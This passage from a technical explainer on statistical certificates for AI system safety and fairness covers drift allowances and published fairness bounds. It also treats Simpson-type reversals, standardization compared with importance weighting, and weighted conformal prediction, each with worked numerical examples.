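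The developer can also reverse the calculation instead of choosing the limits in advance. Under a 3% cap, the developer has slightly less than half a point to spare. Older users make up 40% of the target, so their rate can rise by about 1.2 points before the certificate fails, if the other groups' rates don't rise. A doctor or a product manager can judge whether a rise that large is likely. In the medication example, older users' rate rose by 2 points. The actual overall rate of 2.9% was still below the cap, but the certificate would no longer have supported that claim.

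Caps on the gap between groups are more fragile, because one group's rate can rise while another's falls. The largest gap between the assistant's age groups is 3.5 points, but it can reach 4 points if each group's rate may move by a quarter of a point in either direction.

The limits could come from data instead of judgment. Jin and colleagues measured how far the demographics of two sites differed, in standard deviations, and how far the results differed after reweighting, also in standard deviations. The second difference was usually smaller than the first. They explain this with a model in which many small random changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. Their proposed interval is

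reweighted estimate ± (difference in features) × (standard deviation of outcomes within groups)

where the difference in features is the root mean square of the differences in the features' averages, each divided by its standard deviation in the source. These intervals contained the target's result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Intervals based on a worst case did too, but were much wider. With earlier data from the same sites, the researchers could also estimate the usual ratio between the two differences and use that instead of assuming it was at most 1. A company could do the same with its previous deployments.

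The method suits small, accidental differences between similar sites. Jin and colleagues warn that it may not apply if, for instance, one study recruits students and the other only middle-aged people. The method also gives very wide intervals for rare events after a large shift. With the assistant's three age groups scored 0, 1 and 2, the average score moves by 0.9 standard deviations between source and target. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 1% is about 10 percentage points. Multiplying the two would give an allowance of about 9 percentage points on a predicted rate of 2.1%.

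### Certificates for limited change

Several groups of researchers have derived bounds for populations within some mathematical distance of the source. Someone has to choose that distance, and the usefulness of each bound depends on how good that choice is.

#### Bounds on the gap between groups

Chen and colleagues bound how much a fairness gap can grow. Suppose the share of qualified people in group g changes by at most B_g, while qualified people keep the same features as before, and so do unqualified people. For two groups,

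parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + Σ B_g × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

The hiring tool in the previous section had rates of 80% and 20%. When the qualified share rose by 20 points in one group only, this bound allowed a gap of 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, which was also the actual gap. If the share could change by 20 points in both groups, the bound would be 24 points. The gap would reach 24 points only if the shares moved in opposite directions, and would stay at zero if both rose by 20 points.

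A second bound covers any change in the features within each group:

parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + Σ √( β_g × (1 − β_g) × V_g )

Here β_g is the group's acceptance rate in the source and V_g is the variance of the importance weights within the group. This bound can be extremely loose. In the previous section's example, the share of each sex living in cities rose from 50% to 90%, and the parity gap went from zero to 8 points. The weights are 1.8 for people in cities and 0.2 for everyone else, so V_g is 0.64 for both sexes, and the bound is 78 points. Even a tool with the same overall rates that accepted women only in cities and men only in rural areas would have a gap of 64 points. A developer who knows the rates in cities and rural areas should standardize instead, which gives the 8 points directly.

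In tests on the census data, the bound for changed features was useful only at some cutoffs when the researchers moved a model between states. The bound for changed qualifications did better on changes over time, overestimating the change in the gap but giving the right order of magnitude. Chen and colleagues note that one cannot simply combine the two bounds when both kinds of change happen together.

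#### Separating proportions from general change

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, divide a population by protected group and correct label, for example into qualified women, unqualified women, qualified men and unqualified men. They then find the highest average error over all populations within a chosen distance of the source. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. For two sets of group shares p_g and t_g, it is

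H = √( 1 − Σ √(p_g × t_g) )

The certificate is tight if only the subgroup proportions can change, meaning that some permitted population has the certified error. It is no longer tight if the subgroups can also change internally, because the method relies on a looser bound for each subgroup.

For the invented assistant, the distance between the source and target age shares is 0.29. If only the age mix can change within that distance, the worst mix has 28% young users, 27% in the middle group and 45% older users. Its rate of unsafe answers is 2.2%, barely above the actual target's 2.1%. If anything can change within the same distance, including how often each age group gets unsafe answers, the worst possible rate is about 24%, which makes the certificate more than ten times higher.

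The distance also predicts harm poorly. In the medication example, the shift inside the oldest group raised the overall rate from 2.1% to 2.9% but increased the distance only from 0.29 to 0.30. A certificate that accounts only for changed age shares, with a distance limit of 0.30, would give an upper bound of about 2.3%, which is below the 2.9% rate.

Kang and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, comparing the certificate with the error in 30,000 artificial populations for each. When only the proportions changed, the certificate was usually close to the highest error. When the subgroups changed too, the gap was larger. Like the Shifty experiments, these tests check the calculation but not the assumptions. The method also covers only targets in which every protected group has the same share of positive labels. If a larger share of one group's applicants is qualified, as in the hiring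 example, the certificate does not apply.

#### Wasserstein audits

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into another. They assign an infinite distance to any change of group or label, so the shares of every group and label stay fixed. Their audit therefore covers only changes in features within these groups and labels, which a demographic shift excludes. A developer who expected both kinds of change could first reweight the data to match the target population's shares and then run the audit.

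In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most a distance δ, and a lender's worst-case approval gap can be calculated exactly. Suppose the lender approves 3 percentage points more of group A than of group B. Another 4% of group A are within δ of approval, and 5% of group B are approved but within δ of losing approval. If all of them cross the cutoff, the gap grows to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 points.

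Other versions limit the average movement across the whole population. The audit is then much more pessimistic when a group is small, because moving every member of that group adds little to the average. A simplified bound in the paper divides the share of all people near the cutoff by the smaller group's share of the population. If 5% of people are near the cutoff and the smaller group is 10% of the population, the bound adds 50 percentage points to the gap.

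The auditor chooses δ. In the main test, Ehyaei and colleagues set it to 0.01, drew 1,000 applications for home-equity credit, trained a classifier and calculated the worst-case gap. They repeated this 10,000 times. The worst case was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as it should be. But the samples came from that same dataset, so the test shows protection against sampling error and does not show how large δ should be for another bank or country.

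The main practical difficulty with all three approaches is judging whether a new population falls within the limit. Few people could judge whether a new country lies within a Hellinger distance of 0.3 or a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, but many more could judge whether older users' rate might rise by 2 points. A limit on each group's rate is therefore usually better for a certificate, even though it is mathematically the simplest.

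### Testing stability with labeled target cases

A pilot in the target population can replace some of this judgment with evidence. The developer randomly samples target users, and reviewers judge the answers by the source test's standard. Indirect standardization uses a total, in which a rise in one group's rate can cancel a fall in another's. It is therefore better to begin with the group that contributes most to the predicted rate, which for the assistant is users aged 60 or over.

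A small sample can reliably detect only large changes. Suppose reviewers check answers to 100 older users, and the developer raises an alarm if 8 or more are unsafe. If the rate is still 4%, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%. If the rate has tripled to 12%, the alarm goes off 92% of the time. If it has risen to 6%, as in the medication example, the alarm goes off only 25% of the time.

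The pilot needs about 680 older users to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4% to 6%, assuming the source's 4% is exact. If the 4% comes from a source test with 1,000 older users, the pilot needs more than 2,000, because the source's rate also has error.

A pilot that raises no alarm does not show that the rate is stable, especially if the pilot is small. To support a limit on drift, the developer needs an upper bound on the new rate. If the rate is still 4%, a sample of about 770 older users has an 80% chance of giving a 95% upper bound below 6%. Such a bound would support an allowance of 2 percentage points for the group, based on data from the target population instead of the developer's opinion.

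Labeled target data, if they already exist, can show where rates have changed most. Liu and colleagues train one model on source data and one on target data, compare their predictions for people with features common to both, and fit a small decision tree to describe where the predictions differ. For one type of model, the region identified between California and Puerto Rico included college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly 35 to 50 hours a week in occupations such as management, law and education. This analysis used 4,000 records from the target. The method is more useful for deciding what to record or test next than for certifying a rate.

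A developer who can run a pilot of this size may not need the stable-rate assumption. If the target's true rate is 2.1%, a random sample of about 2,000 of its users has an 80% chance of directly supporting a 3% cap with 95% confidence, even if the within-group rates have changed. The standardized prediction is then mainly useful before the pilot, for deciding whether the system is safe enough to try and how many users of each age to test.

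## Why can a comparison reverse when groups are combined or divided further?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people with confirmed infections died less often in Italy than in China at almost every age, but the overall death rate among confirmed cases was about twice as high in Italy. The figures below come from *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021). The Chinese data run to February 17, 2020, and the Italian data to March 9.

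| Age | Death rate, Italy | Death rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 40% | 69% |
| 60 to 69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70 to 79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 or over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All cases | **4.4%** | **2.3%** | | |

In the full data, which use ten-year age groups, Italy's rate is lower in every group except the under-10s, where neither country had any deaths. But 60% of Italy's cases were people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's, and the disease was far deadlier for them. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's age mix gives an overall rate of 1.5%, below China's actual 2.3%, while applying China's rates to Italy's age mix gives 5.6%, above Italy's actual 4.4%.

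A comparison that changes direction when groups are combined or divided further is called a Simpson-type reversal. It is named after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about the problem in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900.

Three days later, Italy's death rate was already above China's for people over 70, and by March 19 it would have been higher overall even with China's age mix. Hospitals in northern Italy were reportedly close to collapse by then. But adjusting for age could not correct two problems that von Kügelgen and colleagues point out. Countries tested different kinds of people, and deaths lag behind infections, so some of the Italian patients counted on March 9 probably died later.

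### Two audits on two populations

Two developers can produce the same reversal by testing each system on its own users.

| System | Unsafe answers, younger users | Unsafe answers, older users | Older users in the audit | Overall rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| B | 0.8% | 4% | 50% | 2.4% |

B is safer for both age groups, but A would get a certificate under a 1.5% cap and B would not. A hospital that chose A on this evidence would have the less safe system for patients in both groups.

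Any common set of weights corrects the comparison. A's overall rate minus B's is then

younger share × 0.2 points + older share × 1.0 point

which is positive whatever the shares are. With the age mix from A's audit, for instance, B's rate would be 1.1%. Neither certificate was false, since B's users did get more unsafe answers than A's. The mistake was to treat the two overall rates as a comparison of the systems.

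The populations don't have to differ this much for a reversal to occur. B would have looked worse than A if more than about 19% of the users in its audit had been older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal is impossible if both systems face the same mix of groups, which an evaluator can arrange by giving both the same questions or by assigning users to them at random. It is also impossible if one system's highest group rate is below the other's lowest, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates.

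Reversals are rare in random data, with a chance of 3% or less in simulations cited in the encyclopedia. But real populations don't differ at random. For example, a system that works well for older people may attract more of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared 12 populations and found that in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs, the age mix and the death rates at each age pushed the overall rate in opposite directions. This doesn't always reverse the comparison, but it makes overall rates a poor basis for comparing populations.

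### When the ranking depends on the population

If each system is better for a different group, the overall ranking depends on the group weights chosen, even when both systems use the same ones. Suppose system C gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of younger users and 6% of older ones.

| System | Overall rate, 10% older users | Overall rate, 20% older users | Overall rate, 50% older users |
|---|---|---|---|
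| A | 1.40% | 1.80% | 3.00% |
| B | 1.12% | 1.44% | 2.40% |
| C | 1.05% | 1.60% | 3.25% |

C is the best of the three when 10% of users are older and the worst when half are. It beats B only while older users make up less than about 13% of the population. Near that share, even a large test would not reliably show which of the two is better. With 10% older users, C leads B by 0.07 percentage points, but tests of 10,000 users per system would measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

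Demographers had the same difficulty choosing a standard population, and the International Statistical Institute discussed it at several meetings around 1900. Keiding and Clayton describe how Pearson and Tocher tried in 1915 to derive the standard from the data, by choosing the weights that made the difference between two places most statistically significant. Some of those weights could be negative, which Pearson and Tocher called "irrational."

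The United States eventually settled the matter by policy. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998) acknowledged in *Age Standardization of Death Rates* that no standard is "correct". Switching from the 1940 weights to those of 2000 nearly doubled the adjusted death rate for 1995, from 504 to 919 per 100,000. It had less effect on the trend, changing the decline since 1979 from 12.6% to 9.2%. According to the US health department (HHS, 1998), experts at two federal workshops had agreed that the choice of standard was arbitrary and that comparisons tended to be similar with any standard.

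Cancer was an exception because, between 1979 and 1995, its death rate fell by 20% among people aged 25 to 64 but rose by 15% among those aged 65 or over. Applying the 1940 weights to the rates that Anderson and Rosenberg report for three broad age groups gives an overall fall of 3.5%, while the 2000 weights give a rise of 1.6%.

*Look before you leap* (1999), a paper on age standardization that uses Canadian health data, shows when a comparison avoids this problem. A ratio of two standardized rates has to be the same in every group, and so does a difference if that is the comparison being made. A's rate is 1.25 times B's for both younger and older users, so it is 1.25 times B's with any weights. But the difference between their rates changes with the weights, from 0.28 points when 10% of users are older to 0.60 points when half are.

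A hospital choosing a system should weight each age group by its share of the hospital's own patients, so it doesn't need an agreed standard for the weights. A public ranking has no single set of users, so it should state where the order changes, such as the 13% at which B overtakes C.

### Westergaard's doctors

Common weights correct only for the groups in the calculation. In 1882 the Danish economist Harald Westergaard compared the number of deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from the death rates of men in general. The last column is the standardized mortality ratio at the district's own rates.

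| District | Doctors' deaths | Expected at national rates for each age | Expected at the district's rates for each age | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 108 | 98 | 156 | 0.69 |
| Provincial towns | 159 | 143 | 183 | 0.87 |
| Rural districts | 74 | 60 | 53 | 1.40 |
| Denmark | **341** | **301** | **392** | **0.87** |

Medicine looks like an unhealthy profession after adjusting for age alone, with a ratio of 341/301, or 1.13, but a healthy one after adjusting for district as well, with a ratio of 0.87. The ratio falls because many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were about 1.6 times the national rates for men of the same ages. Both ratios are more than two standard errors from 1, so either conclusion would have passed the usual check for chance. The 0.87 still combines districts with different results, since rural doctors died more often than their neighbors.

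An age-standardized certificate can fail in the same way. In the earlier medication example, the assistant's 4% rate for older users combined 2% for routine questions and 10% for questions about medication. Suppose a rival has rates of 1% and 8%, but its developer tested it where three quarters of older users' questions were about medication, instead of one quarter. The rival is safer for both kinds of question, yet its overall rate for older users is higher, at 6.25%. Changing the age weights cannot correct this, because the two groups of older users asked different mixes of questions.

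Dividing the data further until the results stop changing, as Westergaard advised, is often useful but doesn't prove that the answer is right. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, points out that every added variable could reverse the comparison again. In one of his hypothetical examples, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades again once the analyst also adjusts for parents' income. Chance alone can also produce a reversal when groups are small.

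### When dividing is the mistake

Simpson showed that the same numbers may need to be divided into groups in one situation but not in another. His table of 52 cases can show either how many patients recovered with and without a treatment, or how many plain and court cards (kings, queens and jacks) in a pack are red.

| | Treated patients, or plain cards | Untreated patients, or court cards |
|---|---|---|
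| Men, or dirty cards | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women, or clean cards | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

For the patients, the separate figures for men and women are the ones to trust. The treatment helped both, but the benefit disappears in the combined figures because women recovered less often than men and made up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

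In Simpson's example, a baby has dirtied some of the cards in a pack by playing with them, and liked the red cards and the court cards best. Plain cards are more often red than court cards are, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones. But in the full pack, exactly half of the plain cards and half of the court cards are red. Simpson considered the table that combines dirty and clean cards to give "the sensible answer."

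The arithmetic is the same in both examples, so the difference must be in what causes what. A patient's sex can affect both the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery, and comparing patients of the same sex removes the distortion this causes. Dirt is a result of a card's color and type, so sorting by dirt creates an association that the full pack doesn't have. Keiding and Clayton conclude that when estimating a treatment's effect, one can divide the data by causes but not by effects.

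Pearl's back-door criterion is a more exact rule. In a causal diagram like Pearl and Bareinboim's, an analyst should divide by a variable if the treatment does not affect it and if holding it fixed blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Blood pressure fails the test if the treatment changes it. Dividing by some variables that precede the treatment can also distort the result, so checking which came first is not enough.

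Age is usually a safe variable to group users by when comparing two assistants, since an assistant cannot change how old its users are. Grouping users by whether they complained can mislead, because a worse assistant causes more complaints. Comparing the assistants only among users who complained would leave out most of the people the better one served well.

A comparison can also reverse when the boundaries between groups move. Average verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, fell between 1992 and 2002 among students with every high-school grade from A+ to C, while the overall average rose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each group into the group above and so lowered the average in both.

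A developer could create a false improvement in the same way. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 of an assistant's conversations into 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk ones. The low-risk group contains 90 unsafe answers and the high-risk group contains 50. The developer then makes the classifier stricter, which moves 1,000 conversations with 30 unsafe answers into the high-risk group. The low-risk rate falls from 1% to 0.75% and the high-risk rate from 5% to 4%. Standardizing the new rates to the old group shares gives an overall rate of about 1.1%, although the assistant still gives the same 140 unsafe answers, a rate of 1.4%.

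Sometimes an overall rate rises even though every group's rate falls. Pearl cites a theorem that an action which raises the chance of an event in every group also raises it overall, provided the action doesn't change the group shares. The same holds for lowering the chance, so replacing system A with B makes any fixed set of users safer. But if B attracts enough older people to raise their share from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 2.4%, which breaks a 1.5% cap even though each user is safer than they would be with A.

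For a cap on the gap between groups, the choice also depends on what counts as unfair. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and an analysis that accounted for department found a small bias in women's favor. The university as a whole would exceed a 5-point cap on the gap, but departments could still meet it. Dividing by department is right for judging whether departments treated their applicants equally, but it would be wrong for judging the university's total effect on women if the complaint included how the university divided places among departments.

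### Why odds ratios change without any distortion

Some certificates might limit an odds ratio instead of a difference in rates. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives an example in which the odds ratio changes when two equally large groups are combined. The example is recast here with two lending tools that assess the same applicants.

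| Applicants | Approved by tool 1 | Approved by tool 2 | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| Renters | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| All | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 |

Both tools face the same mix of applicants, so there is no confounding, which is distortion caused by another difference between the populations being compared. The difference in approval rates stays at 20 points because each tool's overall rate is an average of its group rates, with the same weights for both tools. Odds don't average this way. A 20-point difference gives a smaller odds ratio when the rates are near 50% than when they are near 0% or 100%, and combining the groups moves both tools' rates toward 50%. The odds ratio would therefore exceed a limit of 2.5 in each group but stay within it overall.

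When both systems have the same group shares, this effect can bring an odds ratio closer to 1 but cannot reverse the comparison. The effect is negligible for rare events. For example, if half of users are older, the odds ratio between systems A and B is 1.25 for younger users, 1.26 for older users and 1.26 overall.

The overall odds ratio can also match the odds ratio in each group when the comparison is unfair. Greenland and colleagues alter their example so that the second population has 1,500 people in the lower-rate group for every 1,000 in the other. For the lending tools, this would mean testing tool 2 on a population that is 60% renters. Its overall approval rate would fall to 36%, and the overall odds ratio would be 2.67, the same as in each group. The problem would show up in the difference in approval rates, which would be 24 points overall but 20 points in each group.

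### What a certificate should report

Kitagawa warned in 1964 that no single summary could replace a detailed comparison of the group rates. Anderson and Rosenberg recommend publishing age-specific rates alongside adjusted ones when the adjusted rates may hide important differences. For an AI system, the certificate should give the number of test cases and incidents in each group. A reader can then calculate each group's share and rate, and the overall rate for any other mix of groups. If several characteristics matter, the certificate should give these counts for each combination, such as older users' questions about medication. Separate tables for age and type of question would not show whether one system's older users had asked harder questions.

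The certificate should also define the groups precisely, including the version of any classifier that assigned people or conversations to them, and state whether the system could have affected group membership. If it compares systems, it should give the weights and the group shares at which the ranking changes. It should report differences in rates even if the formal limit is on an odds ratio. These details cannot reveal a reversal caused by an unrecorded characteristic, so the certificate should name the characteristics the evaluator considered important but could not measure.

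Counts are necessary because percentages alone don't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the audits of A and B each covered 10,000 users. A gave unsafe answers to 90 of 9,000 younger users and 50 of 1,000 older users. B gave unsafe answers to 40 of 5,000 younger users and 200 of 5,000 older users. A's overall rate is lower by 1 percentage point, which is more than five standard errors. If the two age groups are weighted equally, B's rate is lower by 0.6 points, but that is only about 1.6 standard errors. A reader who saw only the overall rates would be confident that A was safer. The counts by age suggest that B is safer, but the hospital would need more tests, especially of A with older users, to be confident of that.

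## How does standardization compare with importance weighting in machine learning?

An evaluator who has counts for each age group can reweight the groups, as demographers do. Machine-learning researchers more often reweight individual cases, giving each source case an importance weight equal to its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the source population.

### Why the two give the same number

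For a finite set of groups, both methods predict the same rate. Suppose the source test has N cases, of which n_g are in group g, and let yᵢ be 1 if case i got an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. Group g makes up n_g/N of the test and t_g of the target, so each of its cases has the weight t_g ÷ (n_g/N). The weighted average is then

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ × yᵢ = Σ_g (t_g / n_g) × (unsafe answers in group g) = Σ_g t_g × r_g

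because a group's unsafe answers divided by its number of cases is its within-group rate r_g. The right-hand side is direct standardization. In the assistant's test with 10,000 users, the weights are the same 0.4, 1 and 4 as before, and both methods predict 2.10%.

Standardization and importance weighting match exactly only if the weights use the group shares in the test itself. Suppose the source population is 10% older users, but the test happened to include 1,050 of them, 42 of whom got unsafe answers. Their rate is still 4%, so standardization adds 1.60 percentage points for them. A fixed weight of 4 would count the 42 as 168 and add 1.68 points.

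Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the assistant, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 800 + 4,000 + 16,000 = 20,800, so the 10,000 cases count as about 4,800. That figure is too high here because the rule treats outcomes as equally variable in every group, and older users have both the largest weight and the most variable outcomes. A random sample of only about 3,100 target users would give the standard error of 0.26 points calculated earlier.

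### What each method holds fixed

The methods differ in what they assume about the two populations. Here, G is a person's group, X is the recorded features of a case, and Y is its label or outcome.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | Features and labels, given the group | Target share of G / source share of G |
| Covariate shift | Labels, given the features | Target probability of X / source probability of X |
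| Label shift | Features, given the label | Target share of Y / source share of Y |

Label shift is the change in prevalence discussed earlier, as when a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. The sick patients in the test then need more weight. Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption, because a person with given symptoms is now more likely to have the disease. Label weights cannot help predict the assistant's rate of unsafe answers, because the label is whether an answer is unsafe, and the developer would need to know that rate in the target population to calculate the weights.

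Weighting by group and weighting by features can each succeed where the other fails. Suppose 25% of users in the source population are older. Medication is the subject of 60% of their questions and 20% of younger users' questions, so 30% of all questions are about medication.

In the first case, the assistant gives unsafe answers to 10% of medication questions from older users, 2% of those from younger users, and 1% of all other questions. The two medication rates could differ because the same advice about a drug is dangerous for a larger share of older users. The share of older users then rises to 75%, while each age group asks the same mix of questions as before.

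In the second case, age makes no difference. The assistant gives unsafe answers to 6% of medication questions and 1% of the rest. The age shares don't change, but after a drug recall, half of all questions are about medication.

| | First case: more older users | Second case: more medication questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Predicted by weighting on age | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Predicted by weighting on topic | 3.5% | 3.5% |
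| Actual target rate | **5.1%** | **3.5%** |

The source records have the same rates of unsafe answers by topic in both cases, 6% for medication questions and 1% for others, so weighting on topic must give the same prediction. That prediction is wrong in the first case because the people asking about medication are now older. Weighting on every combination of age and topic would give the right prediction in both cases. Barrainkua and colleagues use the term "compound shift" for a joint change in features and group.

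### Weights over many features

A developer can count users in three age groups, but almost every message to an assistant is unique, so there are no shares to count. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives input x a probability p(x) of coming from the target, then

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (number of source inputs / number of target inputs)

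With equal numbers of each, a probability of 80% gives a weight of 4, 99% gives 99 and 99.9% gives 999, so small errors in a probability near 1 become large errors in the weight. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated probabilities with a random forest, about 2% were exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

A few cases can strongly affect the estimate even then. If 9,990 cases have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 99, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 1,100, and a single unsafe answer among the ten adds 0.9 percentage points to the predicted rate.

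*KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the weights another way, using kernel mean matching, which chooses them so that the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs on average. Every method needs overlap, meaning that any kind of case that occurs in the target also has some chance of occurring in the source. If a tenth of the target's users write in a language that nobody in the source used, no source cases can be given more weight to represent them. The true weights of the source cases would average 0.9 instead of 1, but software that rescales them to average 1 would hide this. The result would then describe only the other nine tenths of users.

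An evaluator who standardizes by language would notice an empty row in the table. With many features, the developer has to look for such a gap, for example by checking how many target inputs the classifier identifies as target with near certainty.

The two kinds of weight also need different data. Group shares can come from a census or a customer list before anyone in the target population has used the system. Feature weights need a sample of target inputs, usually from a pilot or a similar product's logs, which may contain private messages. But the sample describes actual users and can reveal changes in topic or language that a census doesn't record. The inputs don't need labels, so nobody has to judge the system's answers.

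Sometimes group shares are enough even when there are many features. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that has measured an outcome and wants to make predictions for patients at a second hospital. The second hospital won't say which patients have some sensitive characteristic Z, only what fraction do. If patients with the same Z have the same distribution of other features X at both hospitals, that distribution cancels:

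P_target(Z, X) / P_source(Z, X) = P_target(Z) / P_source(Z)

Under a demographic shift, the weight for the full set of features is the ratio of group shares. Group weighting is therefore a special case of feature weighting when the group is one of the features.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Importance weights can also support a guarantee about individual predictions. Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction so that the interval contains the true value with, say, 90% probability. In its simplest form, a developer trains a model on some of the data, measures its errors on other cases, called the calibration set, and uses roughly the 90th percentile of those errors as the margin. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the margin will be wider. But it requires new cases to come from the same population as the calibration set.

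Suppose a tool predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Its error is always within 2 days for younger patients. For older patients, it is within 2 days half the time and within 4 days five times out of six. If 20% of patients in the source population are older, a margin of 2 days covers 80% + 10% = 90% of patients. In a target population where 60% are older, the same margin covers only 40% + 30% = 70%.

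Tibshirani and colleagues correct this by weighting the errors. Older patients' errors get a weight of 3 and younger patients' errors a weight of 0.5, which makes the weighted 90th percentile 4 days. That margin covers 40% + 50% = 90% of the target. In the exact version, the new case also counts, with its own weight and an infinite error:

share of calibration case i = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x is the new case. If its weight is more than a ninth of the calibration set's total weight, a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. That is a sensible result for a case unlike almost anything in the source.

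Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. They created an artificial shift by resampling the test cases, which leaves the distribution of outcomes given features unchanged. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage with weighting varied more between splits than ordinary coverage did without the shift, and the increase was about what would be expected from the smaller effective sample size.

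*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers an extension of the method to label shift that uses label weights, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the method to predict a full probability distribution instead of an interval.

#### A guarantee for the calibration set in use

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Even without a shift, about half of large calibration sets give intervals that miss more than 10% of the time. A behavioral guarantee therefore needs a stated confidence in the coverage of the intervals in use. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derived bounds that provide this, and Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gave versions that a developer can calculate because they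 have no unknown constants.

In Pournaderi's example, a group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, so its weight is about 21. A calibration set of 10,000 would contain about five members of the group. The effective sample size is still about 8,300, because so few cases have the large weight. A bound based only on the largest weight would treat the 10,000 cases as fewer than 500.

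If misses are capped at 5%, in the worst case they all fall in the 5% of the target with the largest weights. The average weight there is 5.2, so the calibration set has an effective size of about 1,900. Under Pournaderi's formula, the developer must then aim for 3.8% misses to have 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%. A developer who knew only the largest weight would have to aim for 2.5%, and the intervals would be wider.

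Capping the weights also helps if the developer accounts for what the cap removes. Lowering the small group's weight from 21 to 5 leaves out 0.8% of the target, so the developer has to lower the limit on misses from 5% to 4.2%.

Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee further. Pournaderi shows that they raise the miss rate by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. If the age shares in the assistant's target are 20%, 40% and 40%, but the developer thinks they are 25%, 40% and 35%, this limit is 5 percentage points, the share of the population placed in the wrong group. The effect is often much smaller, because a wrong weight does no harm if it is unrelated to the size of the model's errors. But the developer can't tell whether it is smaller from source data and target inputs alone.

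### Universal adaptability

Estimating new weights for every customer is a lot of work. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) instead train one prediction function, p(X), on labeled source data and use it for many targets. For each new target, they average p(X) over a sample of that target's inputs, so they need no target data until they make the estimate.

An ordinary accurate model isn't good enough, because its errors may cancel in the source but not in the target. Kim and colleagues therefore use a version of multicalibration, a property from research on fairness. For every weight function c in a chosen collection, it requires

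| average over the source of c(X) × (Y − p(X)) | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. An algorithm searches for the weight function that violates this most, adjusts the predictions and repeats. If the target's true weight function w is in the collection, and outcomes given features are the same in both populations, then

target average of Y − target average of p(X) = source average of w(X) × (Y − p(X))

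and the error is at most α. Direct standardization is the simplest example. A function that predicts each group's observed rate has errors that average zero within every group, so it is right under any group weights.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys that differ in age, ethnicity and other characteristics. The outcome was whether people died within 15 years. The table shows the actual death rate in the target survey and the error of each estimate in percentage points.

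| Group | Actual rate | Source rate, unadjusted | Importance weights | Ordinary random forest | Multicalibrated random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| 18 to 24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| 75 or over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| White | 18.7% | +18.6 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | +4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |

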